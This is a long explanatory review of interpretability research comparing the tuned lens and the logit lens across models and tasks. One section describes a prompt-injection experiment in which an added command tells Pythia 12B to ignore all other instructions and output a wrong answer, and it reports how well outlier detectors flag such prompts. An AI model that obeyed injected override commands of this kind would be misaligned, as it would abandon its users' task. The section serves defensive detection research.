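*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) applies the stays-first rule to six models and finds that in five of them, more than half of tokens settle in the top quarter of the layers. The share ranges from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, where the median token settles 87% of the way up. However, the divergence from the final distribution falls gradually with depth. The same model's prediction can therefore seem to form late if one looks at the top token, or steadily if one looks at the whole distribution.

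### "It was the best of times"

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) found a large difference between the lenses when tracing how a small 12-layer model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Under the logit lens, words related to this completion appeared only at layers 9 to 11, counting from 0. Under a tuned lens, they appeared from layer 3, six layers earlier.

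The model has 125 million parameters and hidden states of 768 numbers, much like the smallest GPT-2. Unlike in GPT-2, each MLP unit computes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, which represent how strongly two features are present. Some units then compute A·B, which is high only when both features are present, while others compute A·(1 − B), which is high when the first is present and the second is absent. A learned gate mixes some conventional activation into each unit. Attention uses similar products, and penalties during training push A and B towards 0 or 1.

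Oskin wanted a model whose units a person can read one by one, and the resulting model performed about as well at language modelling as a conventional model of the same size. The penalties constrain what a unit detects but not what it adds to the residual stream, so they don't directly push its output towards readable words.

Oskin's lens is also closer to Yom Din and colleagues' method than to the standard tuned lens, because he fitted its maps to predict the state just before the unembedding. He used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In the middle layers, the maps raised decoding accuracy from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. Oskin attributes this gain to the rotation of hidden states between layers.

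For the Dickens prompt, he decoded the separate vectors that the attention and MLP parts add to the residual stream, which he calls writes. A lens's matrix can translate a write on its own because multiplication distributes over addition:

A_ℓ (h + F) = A_ℓ h + A_ℓ F

These are the five highest-ranked tokens for some of the MLP writes:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | swoop, apt, imperson, ang, bal | confusion, highlight, main, frustration, worst |
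| 5 | exact, ada, lethal, ad, fully | opposite, (line break), exact, last, after |
| 9 | est, most, worst, best, least | worst, most, first, longest, hardest |
| 10 | most, best, first, only, new | worst, best, year, only, most |
| 11 | darkest, circle, hearts, happiest, worst | darkest, circle, hearts, happiest, worst |

The attention write at layer 5 decoded to "ever", "imaginable" and "possible" under the tuned lens, all words that often accompany a superlative. Oskin concludes that the middle layers compute an abstract structure, a superlative and its opposite, and that the last layers determine the word.

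However, the two sets of readings also differ in position. The logit lens readings all come from the final position of the prompt. For the tuned lens, Oskin took the reading for each write at the position where it was most relevant to the task. The prompt has ten tokens, so there were up to ten chances to find something relevant with the tuned lens, but only one with the logit lens.

The superlative words in the attention write at layer 5 come from the position of "of" in "best of times". Without a logit lens reading at the same position, one can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the trained map. The model also processes text from left to right, so nothing at that position can depend on the second half of the sentence. The write could be just a response to "the best", although later positions may still use it.

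The early appearance of "worst" and "opposite" is due to the trained map, not the change of position. At layers 3 and 5, both lenses read the same MLP write at the final position. Only four of the 24 tuned readings come from an earlier position, and these two are not among them.

The six-layer figure also depends on the rule for defining onset. It counts from the first layer at which "worst" enters the top five of an MLP write, which is layer 3 under the tuned lens and layer 9 under the logit lens. The tuned lens ranks the word fifth at layer 3 and doesn't list it again until layer 9, where it ranks first. If the rule required first place, the tuned onset would be layer 9, where the logit lens first lists the word.

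The absence of "worst" at layers 4 to 8 is weaker counterevidence than it looks, because what layer 3 writes stays in the residual stream and later layers don't have to write it again. But a layer's write doesn't show how the whole hidden state ranks a word. Layer 3 could add a little evidence for "worst" while hundreds of other tokens still rank above it. The appearance of "worst" at layer 3 therefore marks the first visible contribution to the answer, which may come well before the answer ranks first.

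"Worst" may also appear at layer 3 for reasons unrelated to "best". The same list contains "highlight" and "main", which could follow "it was the" in almost any text, and "it was the worst" is a common phrase. If "worst" still appeared at layer 3 when the same last words followed a different opening, the model would be using only the nearby words there. The model may also have seen the sentence in training, since it is the famous opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. "Opposite" at layer 5 is harder to explain in these ways because it ranks first and doesn't appear in the prompt or the completion, but it is only one suggestive word among more than a hundred in the tuned readings.

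Oskin fitted the maps to whole hidden states, but the example applies them to parts of those states. He found that units within a layer can use different coordinates, so a map that suits most of them can make others less readable. Across the model, 38.7% of the MLP's features led to a recognisable category of words under the logit lens. The share rose to 65.3% when he accepted a reading from either lens, though accepting a second reading could not have lowered it.

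The Dickens example is one prompt in one unusual model from a single training run. Oskin expects conventional transformers to share much of the structure he describes, but the example shows only that a six-layer difference can occur. It is weak evidence of how large the difference usually is.

### Average gains in GPT-2

*Darkness Visible* provides a more even comparison for a model of about the same size with a conventional design, GPT-2 Small. Both lenses read whole hidden states, and the measure is how often the top guess is the correct next token, again with layers numbered from 0:

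| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens is slightly more accurate at layer 3 than the logit lens is at layer 6, a lead of about three layers. At layer 6, the tuned lens is less accurate than the logit lens at layer 8, so its lead is under two layers. The lead is zero at the last layer. These are differences between averages, and the onset for an individual token may move much further or not at all, but they suggest that a shift of six layers is well above what is usual for a 12-layer model.

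In GPT-2 Small, the accuracy of both lenses rises fastest between layers 6 and 8, where the logit lens gains about 6.0 percentage points per layer and the tuned lens about 5.4. Between layers 3 and 6, the gains are about 1.9 and 2.4 points per layer. Training a lens therefore hardly changes where predictions improve fastest, as distinct from where they first reach a given accuracy.

### Facts and word classes

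Researchers can also compare the onsets of different kinds of token by keeping the lens and the rule fixed. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* does this with ready-made tuned lenses for four models, including Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. For each model's final predicted token, the team recorded the first layer at which the token's rank passed each of several thresholds.

One experiment used MQuAKE, a collection of 9,218 facts, with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". The team grouped the answers by length (one, two or three tokens) and kept only those the model got right. Single-token answers first appeared at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3. The first token of a longer answer appeared at about layer 25 in both models, and later tokens appeared at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, the average onsets of the first, second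 and third tokens were about layers 27, 20 and 12.

The later tokens of an answer have an early onset because the preceding tokens make them easy to predict, as "New York" does for "City". The team suggests that the first token of a longer answer takes more layers because the model has to anticipate the tokens that follow it. Another possible reason is that single-token answers may be more familiar names, since tokenisers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones. A model could recall familiar names at earlier layers whatever their length. The averages also come from different sets of prompts. Pythia's three-token answers had 409 prompts for the first token and 924 for the third, so the drop from layer 27 to layer 12 isn't measured on the same set of facts.

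A second experiment ran each model on 100,000 Wikipedia passages for each part of speech and labelled the predicted words automatically. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average in both Pythia and Llama 3. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so close to layer 20. At layer 10, the lens's top prediction matched the model's final prediction almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words.

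Chen and colleagues show a similar order in a response from gpt-oss-120b, using the unembedding without a trained map and their rule for whole distributions. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled in fairly low layers, whereas the answer, "13", and the tokens after "+" or "=" settled much later. After "13" first appeared in the response, it began to surface in earlier layers, as one would expect if the preceding text made it easier to predict. This single example suggests that the order of the word classes doesn't depend on the tuned lens.

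The layer 5 figure for determiners is less reliable than the order. In the first layers, the tuned lens tends to rank frequent tokens first in almost any text, so "the" can rank first before the model has made much use of the context. When the model's final prediction is also "the", a first-crossing rule counts this default guess as an early prediction.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also reports last crossings, which give qualitatively similar results for both facts and word classes. This rules out one source of error, in which "the" ranks first early, drops, and returns to first at the end. But if "the" ranks first from the first layer to the last, the last crossing is early too, even if the model confirmed that choice much later. To tell whether the model settled on "the" early or confirmed it later, one would also need to know how often the lens ranks "the" first at the same layer when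 the model ends up choosing something else.

### Prediction depth and wrong answers

If a model needed more layers for difficult questions, its wrong answers might settle at later layers than its right ones. Kim, Yoo and Oh tested this in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025), using the tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They treated a wrong answer as a sign that the model was uncertain, which is only a rough guide because a model can be confidently wrong. They ended each prompt with an opening bracket so that the next token would be the letter of an answer. They used existing translators for two Llama 3 models and Vicuna 13B, and trained new ones for two Mistral models.

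Some datasets came in several versions, which gave 85 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation between prediction depth and a wrong answer was positive in 81 of them, but it was below 0.3 in 58 and never exceeded 0.484. These counts come from the paper's results table and differ somewhat from the shares in its text, which are 97% positive and 80% below 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 means that prediction depth accounts for 9% of the variation in whether an answer is wrong. Wrong answers therefore tend to settle slightly later, but prediction depth is a poor guide to whether a single answer is right.

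On average, the probability of the chosen letter also rose abruptly at the same layers for right and wrong answers, although it stayed lower afterwards for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues calculated these probabilities by applying softmax to the answer letters alone, so the abrupt rise marks where the model chooses among the options. The letter may become the top token in the full vocabulary at a different layer, because many other tokens can still outrank it when it leads the other letters.

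In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the gap in prediction depth between right and wrong answers was larger on datasets where the model scored better after a correction for chance. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B showed a similar trend, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Kim and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that more competent models may adapt their processing to uncertainty. But the two largest models they tested showed no significant trend, so the evidence is more about how well a model does on particular tasks than about its general ability.

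One of the findings about facts also changes when the answers are wrong. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used Gemini 2.5 to pick out wrong answers that were still attempts to state a fact, and to mark where each one ended. The second token of a two-token answer and the third token of a three-token answer still appeared at an earlier layer than the first token. But multi-token answers did not need more layers on average than single-token ones. The gap between layers 15 and 25 in Pythia therefore applies to correct recall and may not hold for factual answers in general.

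Chen and colleagues instead found that late settling correlated with correct answers. They measured the share of tokens in a written chain of reasoning that settled in roughly the last 15% of the network, which in a 36-layer model means layer 31 or later. Across eight model variants and four mathematics and science benchmarks, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for this share and −0.594 for response length.

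The two findings are compatible because they concern different tokens. Kim and colleagues measured the onset layer of one answer letter per question, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged over everything the model wrote in reaching its answer. Function words settle early, so a response with more equations and fewer connecting phrases would have a larger share of late-settling tokens even if each kind of token settled at its usual depth. The higher share might reflect a more concise style of reasoning rather than extra processing of any particular token.

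The researchers also calculated their correlations in different ways. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups by their share of late tokens and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual responses, so their correlation of 0.687 isn't comparable with the much lower figures for single answers. Each correlation used only five points, and the results for individual models and benchmarks ranged from −0.657 to 0.976.

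## Which models, inputs and tasks benefit from a trained lens

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every family of language models they compared. The advantage is less consistent when researchers use the readings for something else, such as detecting an attack or describing part of an image. Each translator is trained only to match the model's final output, so a trained lens should help most with tasks that need an early estimate of that output.

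### Perplexity across model families

Belrose and colleagues measured the perplexity of both lenses at each layer on text not used to train the translators. In the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger EleutherAI model with the same architecture and training data, the tuned lens had lower perplexity throughout. Its perplexity also varied less between models. They do not explain this, but it would be expected if models differ by chance in how closely their middle layers follow the last layer's coordinates, since a translator can correct a poor match.

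Belrose and colleagues tested each lens on the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, with and without the model's last layer included. The tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity in both cases, so training a translator and keeping the last layer are separate improvements that can be combined. A likely reason, which they do not give, is that the last layer can do things no affine map can, such as bring in information from other positions, while the translator can correct a mismatch that a single layer leaves in place.

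The tuned lens also lowered perplexity in GPT-2, where the logit lens already works fairly well. It made predictions that were already readable more accurate. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave interpretable predictions at layers where the logit lens gave none.

Perplexity is a favourable measure for the tuned lens, because it is closely related to the training loss. Let p be the model's final distribution and q the lens's. If the model is well calibrated, the next token behaves like a random draw from p, and the expected value of −log₂ q for that token is

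−Σ p(v) · log₂ q(v) = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v) + D(p ‖ q)

Averaged over a text, the left side is the logarithm of the lens's perplexity, the first term on the right is the logarithm of the model's own perplexity, and the last term is the loss that training minimises. If the model has a perplexity of 10, a lens that is 1 bit away from it on average has a perplexity of about 20, and one that is 2 bits away has a perplexity of about 40. The perplexity results therefore confirm that the translators still match the final output on new text, but the lens needs to be tested separately on tasks with a different goal.

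### A LLaMA lens on Vicuna

Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA 13B that also worked on Vicuna 13B, the chat model fine-tuned from it. The translators' predictions were much closer to Vicuna's outputs than the logit lens's were.

Reusing trained lenses carries a penalty of up to 0.3 bits per byte on general text. English tokens average about four bytes, so the penalty at the worst layer is over one bit per token.

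It is also surprising that the penalty appeared on general text and not on conversations with an assistant, since training for chat should change a model's behavior most in conversation. The training text may explain this, although Belrose and colleagues don't discuss it. They trained both sets of translators on RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, and also used it for the test on general text. The Vicuna translators had therefore been trained on the same model and dataset used in that test, an advantage neither set had on conversations.

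Belrose and colleagues propose applying one lens throughout fine-tuning, so that researchers could attribute changes in the readings to the model. This could work if fine-tuning leaves the model's coordinates largely intact, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models, and heavier training could shift the coordinates further.

### Prompts with wrong examples

A few-shot prompt gives a language model several solved examples before the real question. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt used the logit lens to study prompts whose examples have wrong answers. They found that predictions from earlier layers were often more accurate than the final output, as if the later layers had copied the mistakes.

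Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on three models that the logit lens could not handle, BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and found the same pattern. In one task, SICK, the model has to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. With wrong examples in the prompt, accuracy in all three models peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and then fell to chance at the final layer.

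This success is a little odd, because the translators learned to match the final output, yet the useful reading here differs from it. The choice of training text probably matters, although Belrose and colleagues don't raise the point. Ordinary text rarely contains a list of deliberately wrong answers, so a translator has little chance to learn what the later layers do with one. If researchers trained translators on few-shot prompts with wrong examples, the translators could learn to predict the copied mistake, and the early peak might shrink or disappear.

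### Injected instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a model processes, and the model follows it instead of its original task. Belrose and colleagues tested whether such an attack leaves a trace in the prediction trajectory. They ran Pythia 12B on nine question-answering and classification tasks, with and without an added command to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

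For each prompt, they recorded the log probability that the lens gave each possible answer at each layer. For tasks with two answers, they recorded the difference between the two log probabilities. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to these layer-by-layer trajectories, using normal prompts only. Local outlier factor (LOF) flags a point whose surroundings are sparser than those of its nearest neighbours. Isolation forest flags a point that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest.

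The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector finds a random injected prompt more unusual than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results with LOF, next to a baseline that uses no lens and the model's accuracy before and after the injection:

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
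| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

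The tuned lens scores higher than the logit lens on seven tasks, the same on MNLI and lower on SciQ. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the tuned lens detects the attack perfectly, while the logit lens does little better than chance.

The choice of detector accounts for much of that difference. With isolation forest, the logit lens scores 0.89 on BoolQ and the tuned lens 0.99. On average over the nine tasks, the tuned lens leads 0.87 to 0.70 with LOF but only 0.85 to 0.79 with isolation forest.

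Belrose and colleagues don't explain why the logit lens does so much worse with LOF, but the way the detectors work suggests a reason. LOF measures distances across all the recorded numbers at once, so a few layers with large, erratic readings can outweigh the rest. Isolation forest splits on one number at a time and places each split within that number's own range, so differences in scale don't affect it. Translators move every layer's readings towards the same final distribution, which should make their scales more similar.

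Decoding the hidden states into answers had no clear benefit over the baseline for detecting this attack. The baseline uses the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the middle layer's hidden state lies from those of normal prompts, allowing for how much normal states vary in each direction. It averages 0.89, slightly above either version of the tuned lens. The tuned lens beats the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, and the baseline wins on MC TACO and SciQ. Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the two methods would work better, since the baseline uses all the dimensions of one layer and the trajectory summarises every layer in a few numbers.

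They also note that detection is nearly perfect where the attack pushes accuracy well below random guessing. The trajectory contains only answer probabilities, so an attack that fails to change the answer may leave little to detect. This could be why the tuned lens does poorly on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the model still answered 62.6% correctly after the injection. The logit lens does better there with both detectors, perhaps because its less accurate readings include other traces of the added line. SST-2 fits the pattern less well, because detection was perfect even though accuracy fell only to about chance for a two-way choice.

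Belrose and colleagues report no control in which a harmless sentence replaces the malicious one, so both the lens and the baseline might be detecting an unusual ending to the prompt rather than an attempt to override instructions.

### Examples that a model learns late

Prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing, could measure how difficult an example is. Belrose and colleagues checked it against the "iteration learned", the earliest training step after which the model's answer to an example stops changing.

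EleutherAI published 143 evenly spaced checkpoints of Pythia 12B from its training. The team recorded the answer of every checkpoint to every example, without solved examples in the prompt, and found the step at which each answer settled. They then measured prediction depth in the finished model with both lenses. The Spearman correlation between the two measures, which compares only rank orders, was as follows:

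| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| PiQA | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| QQP | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| SST-2 | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| SciQ | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| LogiQA | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| QNLI | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| MNLI | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE | 0.156 | 0.347 |

The tuned lens gives the stronger correlation on eight of the 11 tasks. It averages 0.49, against 0.32 for the logit lens, but QQP and QNLI account for most of that gap. Without those two tasks, the averages are 0.49 and 0.44.

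On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, the logit lens gives a negative correlation between prediction depth, the layer at which the answer appears to settle, and how late in training the answer settled. Examples that settled late in training tend to appear to settle at early layers. The lens's bias towards certain tokens could produce this, although Belrose and colleagues don't offer an explanation. Suppose a lens ranks "yes" above "no" at every middle layer, whatever the question. Every example that the model finally answers "yes" would get a low prediction depth, and the rest would get a high one. Depth would then depend on the model's answer, so its correlation with difficulty could be positive or negative. Training a lens to match the model's final output removes much of this bias.

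But that argument can be only part of the explanation, because RTE and MNLI also have only two or three fixed answers, and the logit lens did better on both. The logit lens leads by only 0.04 on MNLI and 0.02 on WinoGrande, so RTE is the only task where the tuned lens does clearly worse.

The iteration learned is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a model can settle on a wrong answer early in training. Pythia 12B answered only 21.4% of LogiQA questions and 53.0% of QNLI questions correctly. On such tasks, a correlation between the two measures may show only that some answers are more stable than others, not that the model found those examples easy.

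Memorised text seems to be an extreme case of easy input. Belrose and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Pythia 12B on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Once the model had processed "It was the best of times", the lens's predictions became very confident at early layers, which they took as a sign of some memorisation. Early-layer predictions on that sentence, which Oskin also used for his small model, may therefore be a poor guide to less famous text.

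### Weights in place of hidden states

Researchers also use the logit lens on a model's weights. Many weight matrices contain vectors of the same length as the hidden state. Multiplying such a vector by W_U gives a list of tokens that may show what the vector contributes. Belrose and colleagues tested whether passing the vectors through a translator first makes the lists more coherent.

They scored each list by how similar its tokens were to one another in a separate set of word embeddings, and compared the model's real matrices with shuffled copies. In a small Pythia model, the tuned lens raised the scores for the real matrices, but it also raised those for the shuffled copies, from about 0.07 to between 0.12 and 0.15. Only the gap between real and shuffled scores is therefore informative. A translator may turn almost any vector into related tokens because it favours directions that matter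 for the output.

That gap is larger with the tuned lens in five of the eight comparisons in Belrose and colleagues' results table. It is slightly smaller in the other three, all of which concern MLP weights, although the paper describes the gap as consistently larger. In preliminary experiments on larger models, the improvement was much smaller, and both lenses appeared to do poorly.

The team then used the token lists to edit models. An MLP adds up fixed vectors with varying strengths, so they looked for vectors whose tokens seemed toxic and set their strengths to zero. In the smallest OPT model, switching off 20 vectors reduced the share of toxic outputs from 50% to 43% when they chose the vectors with the logit lens, and to 39% with the tuned lens. Perplexity rose by the same negligible amount with both. In four other small models, the edits didn't reduce toxicity significantly with either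 lens.

The training target may again explain the mixed results, though Belrose and colleagues don't make this argument. They trained the translators on complete hidden states, which are very different from a single weight vector. The loss doesn't require a translator to map a weight vector to sensible tokens.

### Judging whether an answer is right

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used both lenses to predict whether a language model had answered a factual question correctly. At each layer and position, they calculated the entropy of the lens's distribution, the rank and negative log probability of the token the model produced, and whether that token belonged to the smallest set of top tokens with a given total probability. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to separate right answers from wrong ones using these features.

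The team had ready-made translators for three LLaMA models and tested them on TriviaQA, which has open questions, and MMLU, which is multiple-choice. These are the AUROC scores:

| Model | TriviaQA, tuned | TriviaQA, logit | MMLU, tuned | MMLU, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.752 | 0.771 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.835 | 0.760 | 0.767 |

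The logit lens does better than the tuned lens in every row, and its classifiers are also more accurate in every case. The differences are small, at most 0.028, and Liu and colleagues tested the lenses for significance only against simpler baselines, not against each other. When they trained a separate classifier for each layer on TriviaQA, neither lens was consistently better. Training the lens probably made no useful difference here.

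Liu and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens adds only an affine map, which scales and shifts the hidden states without adding information about correctness. This is plausible but incomplete. A full matrix also mixes dimensions, and entropy and rank are nonlinear functions of the hidden state, so the two lenses give the classifier different features.

A decision tree trained on labelled answers may compensate for some of the errors that a translator would correct. The tree tests whether a feature lies above or below a threshold, which it learns in training. If the logit lens overstates the entropy at layer 10 by roughly the same amount for every question, the tree can learn a higher threshold. The outlier detectors in the injection experiment had no labelled attacks to learn from, so better readings could help them more.

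The tuned lens's training target may also make it less useful for this task. Liu and colleagues found that classifiers using only the layers before the last did better than classifiers using only the last layer, which suggests that the middle layers contain signs of correctness that the final output lacks. Training a translator to match that output does nothing to preserve a middle layer's disagreement with a wrong answer, although the classifier could need that disagreement.

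### Image tokens

The tuned lens fails most clearly on images. *LatentLens* studies models that combine an image encoder with a language model whose weights stay fixed. The encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, and a small trained network called a connector converts that vector into an input for the language model. The paper examines whether the language model's hidden states at each patch's position correspond to words that describe the patch.

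To measure this, they showed GPT-5 the image with the patch marked, along with a lens's top five words or tokens. The reading counted as interpretable if GPT-5 labeled at least one of the five as related to the patch or the wider image. GPT-5's labels matched those of human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

The team trained tuned lenses for four combinations of models. They chose the three combinations on which the logit lens had done worst and the one on which it had done best. The table gives the percentage of interpretable readings, averaged over layers:

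| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo 7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The only gain is 1.8 points. If the comparison used the same sample as the main experiment (100 patches at each of nine layers), that is about 16 judgments out of 900 and could easily be due to chance. The largest loss is 9.1 points, for OLMo and CLIP. Gains in that pair's early layers partly offset the collapse at layers 24 to 31.

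The last column shows that the hidden states do contain information about the patches. LatentLens compares an image position's hidden state with a large store of hidden states that the same language model produced while processing short descriptions of scenes. It returns the words with the most similar states, without using W_U. Because the descriptions all concern visual things, an accidental match is more likely than with the whole vocabulary. But only about 12% of readings were interpretable with a connector that had barely begun training, so accidental matches can't account for most of the result.

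The team reports that the tuned lens failed but does not explain why. One likely cause is the training target. The connector was trained on image captions with a loss that covered only the caption's words, so that training did not teach the model to make a sensible next-token prediction at an image position. The translators learned to match whatever the model outputs there, which need not describe the image. If that output is less descriptive than what the logit lens finds at layer 24, a translator that matches it closely will make the reading at layer 24 worse.

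Even a good next-token prediction may be the wrong thing to look for. In an image that contained printed words, LatentLens returned "couch" for one patch, where the logit lens would give "potato" because it predicts the next word in "couch potato". A perfectly trained tuned lens would tend to do the same.

A translator may also have less drift to correct at image positions. In the *LatentLens* experiments, the cosine similarity between a text token's hidden state and its input often dropped below 0.4 by layer 4, while at image positions it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. The hidden states at image positions could still be mismatched with the output's coordinates, but the mismatch would be much the same at every layer instead of growing with distance from the output.

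Vector length is a less convincing explanation. Vectors at image positions are often ten to a hundred times as long as those at text positions, which could make training unstable. However, OLMo has much shorter image vectors than LLaMA 3 or Qwen2, and its tuned lens lost the most. The training set was also less than a fiftieth of the size in the original recipe, which could have contributed. The team's results don't separate these causes.

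### Agreement between models

Researchers often study an open model hoping that their findings will apply to a closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how closely different models agree and used a lens to find the depth at which the agreement appears. They gave BoolQ questions to four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded the log-odds of "true" against "false" at each layer. They also deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the squared correlation between the two models' measurements.

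Under the logit lens, the models' responses to deleted sentences had almost nothing in common in the first half of the network, with an r² of about 0.08 or less. The r² rose steeply between 55% and 70% of the way through the network and reached about 0.40 at the end. This late rise could be an artefact of reading early layers with the wrong coordinates, so Chlenski and colleagues repeated the analysis with tuned lenses trained on other BoolQ questions. They saw no sign that the choice of lens significantly affected their results.

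Part of this outcome follows from the measure, although Chlenski and colleagues don't point this out. Leaving normalisation aside, the tuned lens's bias vector shifts the log-odds at a given layer by the same amount for every prompt. A constant shift doesn't change a correlation, and it cancels when the log-odds after a deletion are subtracted from those before it. The bias vector can therefore barely affect the result. Only the matrix could, by picking out a direction in the early layers that already separates "true" from "false". If the model hasn't yet computed the answer, or holds it in a form that a linear map can't extract, changing the lens won't make the models agree any earlier.

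The result is also consistent with the lower KL divergence that tuned lenses usually achieve. A lens can move much closer to the final distribution by getting the probabilities of thousands of other tokens right, without changing the contrast between two answers.

Chlenski and colleagues call the check exploratory. It used 100 held-out prompts, one random seed and only some layers, and the amount of training differed between models. The check could have missed a shift of a few layers, but it gives no reason to think that the late rise in agreement comes from using an untrained lens.

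## Whether the model uses what the tuned lens reads

To test whether a translator relies on features that the later layers ignore, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the lens's reading and the model's output change together.

### Directions that a probe uses and the model ignores

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear probes to read a person's birth year from Llama 2 7B's hidden state at layer 8, at the last token of the person's name. Each probe has a direction in the residual stream along which its estimate of the year rises. To test whether the model uses that direction, they took the state's component along it from a prompt about one person and inserted it into a prompt about another. The prompts ended with "was born in 19", so the next digit gave the decade. If the model used the direction, its answer should have moved towards the first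 person's decade.

Ordinary least squares gave the most accurate probe, with a mean squared error of 0.07 on a scale where the birth years have a variance of 1. But swapping along its direction left the squared error between the model's decade and the first person's at 13.7, the same as without a swap. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave a less accurate probe, with an error of 0.25. But with the penalty that worked best in the swaps, swapping along its direction reduced the error in the decade to 7.1. A direction trained on the outcomes of the swaps did only slightly better, at 6.4.

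The formula for a probe's weights explains the difference. In coordinates where the dimensions of the hidden state don't correlate with one another, the weight on each dimension is

w = covariance with the target / ( variance + λ/n )

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. Suppose one dimension has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.05 and 10, so the probe depends mainly on a dimension that hardly varies. If λ/n is 1, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.001.

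The team fitted and scored the Llama probes on the same 8,000 prompts, and each probe had 4,096 weights, so some of the least-squares probe's accuracy came from fitting noise. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because Emneby and colleagues got a similar result with a small transformer for which they could list every possible sequence of up to eight tokens. The unpenalised probe was again the most accurate, and its directions were almost at right angles to those that controlled the output.

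A tuned lens is less prone to this problem than a least-squares probe, though the problem can occur with either. The lens's training starts from the identity matrix, lasts only 250 steps and includes a weight penalty, all of which discourage large weights on dimensions that hardly vary. Yom Din and colleagues' matrices may be more prone to it because they were fitted by regression without a penalty.

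### Causal basis extraction

Belrose and colleagues first tested whether the directions that matter to the tuned lens also matter to the model. They defined the influence of a direction v on a function f as the average change in f's output when one erases v from the hidden state:

influence(v; f) = average over h of D( f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)) )

Here f turns a hidden state into a distribution over tokens, and r(h, v) is the state after erasing v. Erasing a direction means replacing the state's component along it with the average component over a large sample of text. If v has length 1 and h̄ is the average hidden state, then

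r(h, v) = h + ( v · (h̄ − h) ) v

Setting the component to zero would be simpler but could mislead. If the component always lies between 49 and 51, it carries very little information about the text, but the lens may depend on it as a constant, much as it depends on b_ℓ. Setting it to zero would move the state by about 50 and could ruin the reading, which would make the direction look important. Replacing it with its average would move the state by at most about 1.

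The method, which they call causal basis extraction, has five steps:

1. Search for the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens at layer ℓ.
2. Search for the most influential direction at right angles to all those found so far, and repeat, up to one direction per dimension.
3. Sort the directions by their influence on the lens.
4. Run the model on a sample of text, erase one direction from the hidden states at layer ℓ, and let the later layers continue from the altered states.
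5. Measure the KL divergence between the model's normal and altered outputs, and do the same for every other direction.

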